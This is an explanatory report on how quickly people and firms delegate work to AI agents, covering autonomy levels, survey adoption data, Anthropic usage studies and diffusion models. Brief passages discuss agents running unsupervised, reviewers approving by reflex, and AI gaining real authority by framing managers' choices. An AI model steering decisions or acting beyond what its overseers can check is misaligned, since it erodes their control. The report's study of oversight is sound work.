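# How Fast Will People and Firms Delegate to AI Agents? Adoption Curves, Social Norms and the Value of Hesitation

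## What it means to delegate a task to an AI agent

Delegating a task to an AI agent means letting an AI system carry it to completion without a person approving each step. The system can take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Software companies began selling such agents widely around 2025, and people already use them to write programs, answer customers and process bills. How quickly people and firms will hand over work that matters depends on what the agents can do, their price, the law, how far people trust the systems, and what colleagues and customers think of somebody who relies on one.

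A bookkeeper at a small furniture maker receives a €4,800 invoice from a timber supplier. She has to check that the timber arrived and the price is right, record the bill, and send the money to the correct bank account. An AI system can take part in this work at four levels.

At the lowest level, the AI advises. Ramp, an American company that sells invoicing software, describes agents that summarise a supplier's history, contract terms and earlier bills and recommend approval or a closer look. The bookkeeper reads the recommendation and pays the bill herself.

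At the next level up, the AI drafts work for a person to approve. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a product that watches a mailbox for invoices, reads the amounts and dates, matches each bill to a known supplier and prepares a complete entry for the accounts. It stops for help when it cannot identify the supplier, and it never posts an invoice without a person's approval. Microsoft still calls the product "autonomous", so that label is a poor guide to the level of delegation.

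At the next level, a person approves a task once and the AI then carries it out. In October 2026, the payments companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust began a pilot that lets agents start and complete payments of approved invoices through suppliers' own websites (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*).

At the highest level, the AI acts alone. Ramp's *Agentic payments explained* (2026) describes agents that decide what to buy, when and from whom, within rules the firm has set and without anyone approving each payment. The bookkeeper finds the €4,800 in the payment log afterwards. Ramp sells this kind of software, so its account is better evidence of what is available than of what customers use. However, the analyst firm Forrester reports that some companies already let AI do particular kinds of invoice work from start to finish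 with minimal human intervention.

Another scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Products on the market already cover most of that range. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents thirty of them, describes chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as carrying out one set of actions and then waiting for the next instruction. It places agents that operate a web browser near the top of the scale, and with some of these the user cannot easily step in until the agent has finished.

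The number of autonomy levels matters less than which actions each level covers. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs that has only three settings (assist, approve and autopilot). Under the default setting, the agent may read logs freely and change files inside the user's own project. It always needs the user's approval to submit a job to the computing cluster, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The bookkeeper could likewise let her agent read every invoice unsupervised but keep the release of money for herself.

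### Agents, delegation and tasks that matter

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Microsoft's invoice drafter might not qualify under OpenAI's definition, since it cannot finish without a person. This is a problem for studying delegation, because researchers need to measure how much independence people grant, and a definition that requires independence leaves out everyone who grants little.

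Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) avoids this problem with a simpler working definition, which this report also uses: an AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions. A chatbot that can only answer questions is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when somebody connects it to the company's bank account, even if it has to ask before making a payment. Feng and colleagues add that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can have a great deal. Tests of an agent's ability therefore don't measure how much people delegate to it.

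*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work, so it also involves accountability for the outcome. When the AI advises or drafts, the bookkeeper transfers hardly any authority. When it acts after she approves, she keeps the decision and hands over the execution. When it acts alone, she hands over both.

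Delegating a task to an AI agent means letting it work without a person approving each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at points chosen according to how risky and reversible the action is. Someone who approves a plan and inspects the result has delegated the steps in between.

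*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses "delegation" more broadly, to include any case where a person adopts an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking, even if the AI takes no action itself. By that standard, a bookkeeper who asks a chatbot whether an invoice is genuine and pays it based on the answer has delegated. This kind of reliance is real, but it is hard to observe because it depends on how carefully the person thought. Agents that act at least leave records, such as permission settings and payment logs, so "delegation" here refers only to them.

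A task is consequential if failure would do serious damage, if the result is hard to reverse, or if a named person must answer for it. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sort an agent's possible actions in a bank into twelve classes, largely by reversibility. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, and a person can correct an internal note. Releasing a wire transfer and reporting suspicious activity to the authorities are both irreversible, and the report also has legal effect. Tomašev and colleagues draw the same contrast between drafting an email and sending it. They also ask how hard a result is to check, which matters because a person can safely delegate more when mistakes show up quickly.

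Singapore's government has published a framework for firms that use agents. According to Fintech News Singapore, it keeps humans ultimately accountable for what agents do and calls for human approval at defined checkpoints, especially before irreversible actions such as payments. Paying the timber invoice is consequential even though the sum is modest, because money sent to a fraudster's account is hard to get back and the bookkeeper would have to explain where it went. Reordering printer paper is less consequential, even if the agent takes the same steps.

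### Adoption and depth

Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. Depth of delegation is how much work and authority an adopter hands over. A July 2025 blog post, *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning*, divides AI use more finely into how many people use it, how often, for what share of their tasks, for which tasks, and with what "posture", meaning whether they avoid AI for a task, supervise it closely or let it finish alone. Depth, as defined here, is close to share and posture combined.

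An imaginary company shows how far adoption and depth of delegation can diverge. It buys an agent licence for each of its 400 employees and requires them to approve every step the agent takes. If the licences go unused, there is effectively no adoption. If all 400 employees use them, adoption is complete, but delegation appears to be zero.

That zero depends on reviewers actually considering what they approve. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking the logs to see whether reviewers take their time and sometimes edit or reject a proposal. Where the logs show consistent reflexive acceptance, they classify the agent one tier higher on their scale of autonomy, whatever the software settings require. They also suggest occasionally slipping harmless errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission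 requests, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Even an attentive approver may control less than she thinks. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI the distinction economists Aghion and Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal authority. So a company may be delegating a good deal even though its employees sign every approval and its managers believe they delegate nothing.

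The other company is the same size, but only three people in its finance department use agents, and those agents run overnight with nobody watching. Adoption is under one per cent if we count people, but a count of firms would include this company as an adopter just like the first. Neither count measures the lack of supervision, which ought to worry the owners.

The delegation looks deep here, but how deep depends on what the agents are allowed to do. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs constantly in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and very little power to change anything. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point in terms of reversibility. The system's design determines whether a person must approve an action, while the action itself determines whether anyone can undo it. If the three agents spend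 the night matching delivery notes to invoices and leave a list of discrepancies, their users have handed over work but little authority, whereas users who let the agents release payments have handed over a lot of both. Judging by the type of action alone, Hsu and colleagues rate a fully autonomous read-only agent as less risky than an assistant that prepares a wire transfer for one-click approval, although access to sensitive data can make the read-only agent considerably riskier.

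"Unchecked" also covers very different arrangements. In Hsu and colleagues' highest tier, software blocks any action outside set limits, the system falls back to a safe state that the firm has tested, and a person receives notice afterwards. They think an agent with those protections may be safer than one that relies on a supervisor who has stopped paying attention. An agent with no specified limits or fallback gets no tier, and they would have the firm fix it, suspend it or formally accept a high risk. Anthropic similarly argues that supervision does not require approving every action but does require being in a position to intervene when it matters, and nobody at the second company is in that position at three in the morning, when everyone is asleep.

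### Curves, norms and the cost of being seen

An adoption curve plots over time the share of people or firms that have adopted something. It often looks like a stretched S because a few adopt first, the numbers climb quickly as others follow, and growth slows once most of those who will ever adopt have done so. The share at which the curve flattens is its ceiling, which may be well below 100%. Forecasters have formulas for projecting the rest of the curve from its early part.

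*Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning* dates the first secure online purchase to 1994. By 2000, 22% of Americans had bought something online, and by 2016, 79% were doing so. Only 15% were shopping online every week in 2016, however, so an adoption curve would have overstated how much buying had moved online. A curve for AI agents can likewise approach its ceiling while most users still let their agents do nothing more than draft.

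The post attributes the slow start of online shopping mainly to social and cultural norms. A social norm is a shared belief about what other people do (a descriptive norm) or approve of (an injunctive norm). "Most bookkeepers here let the agent pay small bills" is a descriptive norm, and "a careful bookkeeper pays bills herself" is an injunctive one. The two can conflict, as when everyone in an office uses an agent and nobody admits it.

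Yet the remedies in the post's own history of online shopping have little to do with norms. PayPal let people buy without giving their card number to a strange website, Amazon guaranteed purchases from outside sellers, and eBay published ratings. All of these address the fear of losing money. People who hold back for that reason doubt that the service works, regardless of what others think. With AI, the doubt may come from seeing a mistake. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research in which people rejected automation after observing its errors.

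A social penalty is a loss of standing that a person suffers, or expects to suffer, for relying on AI. The bookkeeper may be confident that the agent will pay the timber merchant correctly and still make the payment by hand, because she thinks her manager would consider her lazy or replaceable. Experiments have measured this kind of judgement. The penalty applies even when the payment is correct, so it is separate from blame for a payment that goes wrong, which is an ordinary consequence of failure.

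One way to tell a bookkeeper's private doubt about an agent from the social penalty for using it is to ask what would change her mind. Proof that the agent makes no mistakes would remove only the doubt, and a guarantee that no one would find out would remove only the penalty. In practice the two are linked, since a manager may look down on her for delegating because the manager doubts the agent. And when three colleagues let their agents pay bills for a year without trouble, she learns both that the practice is normal and that it works, so you can't tell from rising adoption alone which of the two had been holding her back.

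Hesitation here means that social norms keep a person from delegating a task, even though delegation is available and would be privately worthwhile. It may help explain what Anthropic calls a deployment overhang, the gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy that users give them. Private doubts, legal duties and unfamiliarity could produce the same gap, so its size doesn't measure hesitation.

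How fast people and firms will delegate consequential tasks, and how far ahead anyone can forecast it, depend partly on what makes them hesitate. If the main obstacle is private doubt, delegation should speed up as agents improve and evidence that they work accumulates. If it is social norms, delegation may barely increase for years and then rise suddenly once enough people have seen enough others do it.

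Hesitation may reduce the harm from delegation or only postpone it. Suppose the agents on sale this year have a flaw that sends one payment in ten thousand to the wrong account, and social disapproval keeps most bookkeepers from using them for two years. If somebody repairs the flaw in that time, the delay has spared people losses. But such flaws tend to show up in use, so if few people use the agents, the flaw may still be there when the disapproval fades, with many more firms ready to start using them at the same time.

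## How much people and firms delegate in 2026

National statistics agencies count the firms that use AI but know much less about how much work those firms delegate to it. Most of the evidence on delegation comes from companies that sell AI and can see how their customers use it.

### How many firms use AI

About 41% of American firms with 250 or more employees were using AI by October 2026, according to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 firms every two weeks. The share was 33.5% among firms with 100 to 249 employees, 21.1% among those with five to nine, and 23.3% among the very smallest firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated these figures by averaging the latest six rounds for each size of firm.

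Most American firms are small, so the figure for all firms is much lower. It stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The figure is higher when counting workers instead of firms. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, but those firms employed 32% of workers. In a town with nine two-person workshops and one factory of 400 people, if only the factory used AI, 10% of firms would have adopted it, but 96% of workers would have an employer that had.

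None of these figures goes back further than November 2025. For the two years before that, the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The furniture maker whose bookkeeper uses AI to read invoices should have answered no, because bookkeeping is not part of producing furniture. On 17 November 2025, the Bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and the same firm could answer yes. The measured share jumped from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new question, which captured uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old one had missed.

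The change made the survey more accurate but the trend harder to follow. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart based on the old question that seemed to show AI use among large firms falling from about 14% in July to 12% in August. Willison's figures for large firms under the new question run from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October, but they don't show whether the earlier dip was real. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, published by the software company Ramp, quotes no official position on this but reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change because it meant starting the series again. Ramp supported it. Anyone who fits an adoption curve to these data has to start in late 2025 or guess how to join the old and new series.

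The wording changed again in the round that began on 19 October 2026, so the 41% figure predates the change. Following an executive order, the Bureau now asks whether a firm uses "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new name may confuse some firms, but the new examples could matter more. They include generative tools for marketing, product design and coding, none of which were among the examples in the November 2025 question. The St. Louis Fed economists suspect that a short, general question with few examples makes firms overlook some of the AI they use. If they are right, the longer list could raise the measured share even if firms' use of AI stays the same.

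The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the share of firms with ten or more employees using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. The share was 49% among firms with at least 250 employees and 28% among those with fewer than ten. Use varied more by industry, from 58% in information and communication to 13% in construction.

This looks well ahead of the United States, but ONS asks firms which AI technologies they use, whereas the Census Bureau asks one general question. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, also gives firms a list of eight technologies. The St. Louis Fed economists used the European answers to estimate what a similar survey would find in America. In Europe, on average, five times as many firms used AI for any purpose as used it in production. Scaling up the American production figure of 7% for early 2025 to match the European pattern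 gave 34%. The Census Bureau's own broader question later found only half that. The economists think differences in survey design may help explain the gap.

Executives report the highest adoption figures. *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of senior executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, found that 69% of firms were using AI. The ONS cites the survey's figures of 78% for the United States and 71% for the UK, the latter twice the ONS's own estimate. Executives answer for the whole firm, so one team using AI to sort customer emails is enough for them to say yes, while official surveys tend to pick up use in particular functions. The St. Louis Fed economists add that much of the difference comes from how researchers weight the answers, since surveys that give large firms more weight find more adoption.

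Workers' own answers fall in between. ONS found that 55% of employed people in Great Britain used AI for work or education in mid-2026, which includes those who used it only for education. In early 2026, 43% of American workers reported using generative AI in their jobs. Some of them use it on their own initiative, whether or not their employer would report having adopted AI.

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from 17% to 78% in surveys taken within about a year of each other. Most of that range reflects differences in who answers and what counts as using AI. The ONS series is the most useful of these for judging how fast adoption is moving, because its published trend runs from 2023 to 2026 without a visible break. It still depends on what firms report about themselves, and managers may have become more willing to call ordinary software AI.

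### How much adopters hand over

Adoption among UK firms with ten or more employees almost tripled in under three years, but the average number of AI technologies per adopting firm rose only from about 1.4 to about 1.6. ONS concedes that this is an imperfect measure of depth. A firm that replaces a chatbot with an agent that can pay suppliers may still be using one technology, a large language model. ONS therefore asked firms directly in June 2026. Only 10% of adopters with ten or more employees described their use as extensive, and 15% said more than half their staff used AI in their daily work. Large firms were more likely than small ones to be unsure how many of their staff did, which is understandable given their size.

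People and firms that use AI extensively don't necessarily delegate to it. The UK government commissioned a survey that asked about agents, which the consultancies IFF Research and Technopolis Group conducted with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. Only 16% used any AI. Among those users, 85% had tools for language and text generation, while agents were the least used kind of AI. Software companies were just beginning to sell agents widely then, so the survey is a starting point for measuring growth but a poor guide to late 2026.

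Firms can misjudge their own use of AI, but AI companies have records of what their users do. Anthropic publishes some of its records in the Economic Index, a series that divides use of its model Claude into automation, where the user assigns a task and gives little further input, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on the task together. In September 2025, Anthropic found that automation made up 77% of business use through its API, which lets a company's software call the model directly, and about half of use on the chat website Claude.ai.

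The trend since then is unclear. The trade publication PPC Land reported that augmentation accounted for 53% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025. Automation fell sharply in the API data over the same period, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified, so it does not show that businesses were taking work back from AI.

Automation in this sense also differs from delegation, because a user can get work done with little effort without giving the AI any authority. "Translate this document" counts as automation even if Claude only returns the text. Asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual also counts, although the user reads every version and sends the email herself.

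Anthropic came closer to measuring delegation in its mid-2026 Economic Index report, by rating from 1 to 5 how much of the decision-making people left to Claude. Sessions in Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming, scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in ordinary chat or Cowork, an agent product for other kinds of work. About two thirds of the difference arose because people left more to Claude on the same kinds of task, and the rest because they used Claude Code for different tasks. To produce a blog post, a typical chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session took a single instruction.

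Part of this gap may come from the models, since Claude Code sessions run on Anthropic's most capable ones far more often. But when Anthropic compared only sessions that used Sonnet, its mid-range model, a gap of 0.26 points remained. People who choose Claude Code may also be more inclined to delegate, which this comparison can't rule out. Still, it suggests that delegation can deepen without better models, as people move from a chat window to a tool designed to work by itself.

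The same report links usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. After adjusting for occupation, the automated share of women's sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than that of men's. But women made up only 12% of the sample, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, occupations that account for 4% of American jobs. The respondents are keen users of one company's product, so their habits are a poor guide to those of a typical office. Usage records from the AI search company Perplexity have the same limitation. Productivity and learning tasks dominated in a 2025 analysis of those records by Yang and colleagues, which Anthropic's researchers cite, but Perplexity's users are not a cross-section of the public either.

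### Anthropic's study of agents at work

The most detailed evidence on how much independence people give agents comes from a study Anthropic published in February 2026. The researchers used records from Anthropic's API and from Claude Code. The API carries traffic from thousands of customers in many industries, but Anthropic sees only separate tool calls there, meaning single actions such as reading a file or sending a message, and cannot reliably tell which belong to the same job. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could follow a piece of work from beginning to end, though nearly all of it was programming. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves, and checked its judgements against internal data where they could.

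Anthropic first measured the length of Claude Code's turns, the stretches it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, which is all an adoption curve would have shown. New users give agents less autonomy, so their arrival can hide growing delegation by existing users.

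Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. The researchers found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets this difference as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that some users may have been changing the default to suit their preferences.

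Self-selection may also explain the difference. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out five months later had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to let it run from the start, while more cautious users may have stopped using it or used it less. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to separate self-selection from learning. Both probably contribute, but only learning would lead a new group of cautious users, such as bookkeepers, to delegate more as they gained experience.

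Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. This makes sense if beginners check each action beforehand, while veterans let the agent work and stop it when it goes wrong. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic sees the pattern as evidence that experienced users keep supervising, though it acknowledges that they may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more help.

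Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of these pauses it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. So the user's settings only partly determine how independently an agent works. A company that trains its model to ask fewer questions would increase delegation without any user deciding to delegate more.

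For work outside Claude Code, the researchers analysed 998,481 tool calls from the API, 73% of which involved a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine to run), presumably because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, which Anthropic would not see.

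Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible. An agent takes many actions to finish one task, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible step could be much higher. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent takes 124 steps, such as reading the invoice and comparing the order with the delivery note, before it pays the bill. Only 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, but every task it completes ends with money leaving the account. On the other hand, the figure could overstate the risk, because Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and most such emails do no harm.

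Anthropic concluded that there was a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that people use models for less than the models can do. Its evidence suggests such a gap but doesn't establish its size. Turn lengths rose smoothly, whereas they should have jumped with each new release if they depended only on what models can do. This suggests that people's habits or improvements in the product also played a part. Anthropic also found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models improved in those months too, so staff may simply have been delegating more as the models became more capable.

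The comparison with capability tests needs even more care. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas the longest Claude Code turns lasted about 45 minutes. As Anthropic points out, METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent may do the same work in far less. METR also counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. Someone who needs the right answer 95% of the time has good reason to hand over shorter tasks, and the gap between those tasks and METR's figure isn't unused ability. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, so if users' habits have changed slowly, the amount of unused ability has grown.

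Two later Anthropic studies suggest how those habits have changed, though neither repeats the first. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, delegating the rest to Claude. Claude took around ten actions per instruction. The figure was 12 in sessions where Anthropic rated the user's knowledge of the subject as expert, and five in novice sessions.

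That study leaves out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. This is a serious gap, because people probably supervise those sessions least.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to monitor the agents. According to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

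Anthropic is a very unusual workplace, since its staff build the product and have every reason to use it. Its experience still shows that people can be entirely willing to delegate and yet leave agents idle because nobody has time to answer them. An overhang at such a company would have little to do with social norms.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells agents, and it used the February study to argue against rules that would make people approve every action. The figures are still useful, partly because so few others can collect them. But they come from one supplier, whose own model did the classifying. They also cover only people who had already chosen to use an agent, so they don't show how many people considered one and decided against it.

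### Consequential tasks outside software

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study. Back-office work made up 9.1% and finance and accounting 4.0%, according to a breakdown on the blog of Cosmic, a software vendor. These are shares of actions, and programming agents take many small actions, such as repeated edits to the same file. Anthropic also acknowledges that its sample over-represents software engineering. Finance and back-office tasks may therefore make up a larger share of the jobs people delegate than of the actions agents take.

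Agents did take on some work where mistakes matter. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Retrieving patient medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, which suggests that staff were asking for particular records. Cryptocurrency trading scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. Few groups scored high on both. The riskiest group involved hiding code that steals access keys, but Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups were security tests. To protect customers' privacy, the method also discards any activity that only a few of them carry out, so if three banks had let agents approve loans, this would probably not have appeared in the data.

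The researchers give a reason to expect slower progress outside software. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but checking a legal argument or a set of accounts may take as much expertise as producing one. People who can't easily check an agent's work have less chance to learn that they can trust it. The bookkeeper is in between. She can compare an invoice with an order in a minute, but may not find out for weeks that the bank details were false.

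Even so, use was spreading by April 2026. Writing and data analysis had grown from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions in six months, and the fastest-growing groups of users outside software were managers, salespeople and lawyers. These groups are based on the user's occupation, so the work can still be programming. A lawyer who has Claude Code write a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts counts as a legal user, but she has delegated programming, and she can test the script on a few contracts she knows. She would be delegating more if she let an agent send the amended contracts to clients.

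The firm surveys can't fill this gap. The Census Bureau's core question doesn't distinguish an agent that pays suppliers from a chatbot that drafts adverts, and the depth questions ONS added in 2026 cover how widely a firm uses AI and how many of its staff use it. The clearest description of agents in use is a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites. They found that the agents firms had put to work tended to be simple and supervised by people.

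Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Many of them said the most valuable uses involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Reorganisation takes longer than buying a licence. A firm that wants an agent to release payments has to decide who sets its limits, who reads the log and who is responsible for mistakes. Until then, the bookkeeper will probably keep releasing payments herself.

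## Adoption curves and what they can forecast

Forecasters can estimate how many firms will use AI in 2030 by fitting a curve to the survey results so far and extending it. The curve is nearly always S-shaped and usually comes from one of two formulas, the logistic curve or the Bass model. Both fit the data very well once a technology has finished spreading. Forecasting is harder because the early part of an S-curve looks much the same whether it will level off at half of all firms or at all of them.

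### From hybrid corn to colour television

In 1943, the rural sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross published a study of the spread of hybrid seed corn among 259 farmers in two Iowa communities. The seed gave better harvests, but farmers had to buy it every year instead of saving their own. A few tried it in the late 1920s, most switched in the 1930s, and by 1941 all but two had. Farmers usually first heard about the seed from salesmen, but neighbours did more to convince them.

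In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in each region of the United States. He summarised each curve by when it began, how steeply it climbed and where it levelled off, and attributed the differences between regions mostly to profit. Seed companies went to the most profitable regions first, and farmers switched faster and more completely where the extra harvest was worth more.

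The sociologists explained the S-curve by the influence of neighbours, and Griliches explained it by profit. The curve alone can't show which explanation is right, just as rising use of agents can't show whether norms or private doubts had been holding people back.

Edwin Mansfield, another economist, applied the idea to firms in 1961. He studied twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and the railways, and assumed that a firm is more likely to adopt an innovation when more of its competitors have, and when it is more profitable or cheaper to install. These assumptions lead to the logistic curve. Some of the innovations reached all the large firms within ten years, while others took more than twenty.

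Everett Rogers drew such studies together in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*, which divides adopters into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, retell his example of the 1932 Dvorak keyboard, which was more efficient than the standard one but never caught on, so a better product does not guarantee an S-curve.

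In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, turned Rogers's description into an equation to forecast sales of household goods, including colour television, which was still spreading.

### The logistic curve

Let F be the share of firms that have adopted and L the ceiling. In the logistic curve, adoption grows in proportion to the firms that already have the technology and to the room left below the ceiling:

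dF/dt = k × F × (1 − F/L)

Here dF/dt is the speed at which the share is rising and k sets the pace. The solution is

F(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − T)))

where T is the date at which adoption reaches half its ceiling. Growth is fastest on that date.

A logistic curve is easier to work with as the ratio of firms that have adopted to firms that eventually will but haven't yet. This ratio grows by the same factor, e^k, every year. If the ceiling is 100%, 20% of firms have adopted and k is 0.5, the ratio is 20/80, or 0.25. A year later it is 65% higher, at 0.41, which means 29% of firms have adopted. Two survey results from different years and an assumed ceiling are therefore enough to draw the whole curve.

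A logistic curve can't start from zero, because with no adopters there is nobody to spread the technology. Bass solved this by assuming that some people adopt without waiting for others.

### The Bass model

Consider a person who will adopt at some point but has not done so yet. In the Bass model, the chance that she does so in the next short stretch of time is

p + qF

per unit of time, where F is now the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people adopt on their own account, because of an advertisement or their own judgement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the pull of those who have already adopted. Multiplying the hazard by the share of people still to adopt gives the growth rate, dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F), and the solution is

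F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

New adoptions peak after ln(q/p) / (p + q) years. If q is smaller than p, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on. To get a number of people instead of a share, the forecaster multiplies F by the ceiling m, the number who will ever adopt. F alone does not determine m.

Researchers usually quote averages of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. Such averages depend on pooling many earlier studies. For example, *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. Most of these applications concerned household goods, but some covered services and farm products, including hybrid corn.

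With these values, people who have not yet adopted do so at a rate of 3% per year at the start. Once half the market has adopted, the rate is 22%, of which 19 percentage points come from imitation. New adoptions peak after about 6.2 years, and half the market has adopted after about 6.5.

If stigma halved q to 0.19, because people who see a colleague use an agent also see coworkers disapprove, half of eventual adopters would have the product about 9.6 years after launch instead of 6.5. After ten years, 52% would have it instead of 81%. These figures are only illustrative, because the averages for p and q come mostly from goods such as refrigerators, and the halving is an arbitrary guess at the effect of stigma. Stigma could also deter pioneers, which would lower p. Halving p instead of q moves the halfway point to about 8.4 years.

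The Bass model can't show whether hesitation prevents delegation or only postpones it. Lowering p or q delays adoption, but the curve still reaches its ceiling. Lowering m reduces the ceiling itself, so some people never adopt. A forecaster who adds stigma to the model therefore has to decide in advance whether stigma delays adoption or permanently reduces it, and the forecast will reflect that decision.

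### Two forecasts from one survey

The Census Bureau's figures for all American firms with employees are a good test of the logistic curve. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every round since the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in the two weeks to 16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, the last round before the Bureau changed the wording again.

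The ratio of adopters to non-adopters rose from 0.209 to 0.326 in 322 days, which gives a logistic growth rate k of about 0.50 a year if the ceiling is 100%. If adoption continues along this curve, about 73% of firms will have adopted by the end of 2030.

If half of American firms never use AI, perhaps because they are small and do physical work, the ceiling is 50%. The ratio of firms that have adopted AI to those that haven't yet but eventually will then rose from 0.53 to 0.97, so k is about 0.69. This curve rises faster but levels off lower, and it reaches about 47% at the end of 2030.

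| End of year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27% | 27% |
| 2027 | 38% | 35% |
| 2028 | 50% | 41% |
| 2029 | 63% | 45% |
| 2030 | 73% | 47% |

The survey data so far aren't enough to distinguish these two futures. Least-squares fits to all 24 rounds, rather than just the first and last, give 72% and 47% for 2030, yet over the survey period the two fitted curves never differ by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. The noise in the survey is much larger than that, with the estimate falling from 18.9% to 17.5% in two weeks in early 2026. One reason for the noise is that, as Willison explains, each firm answers only every twelve weeks, so consecutive rounds cover different firms.

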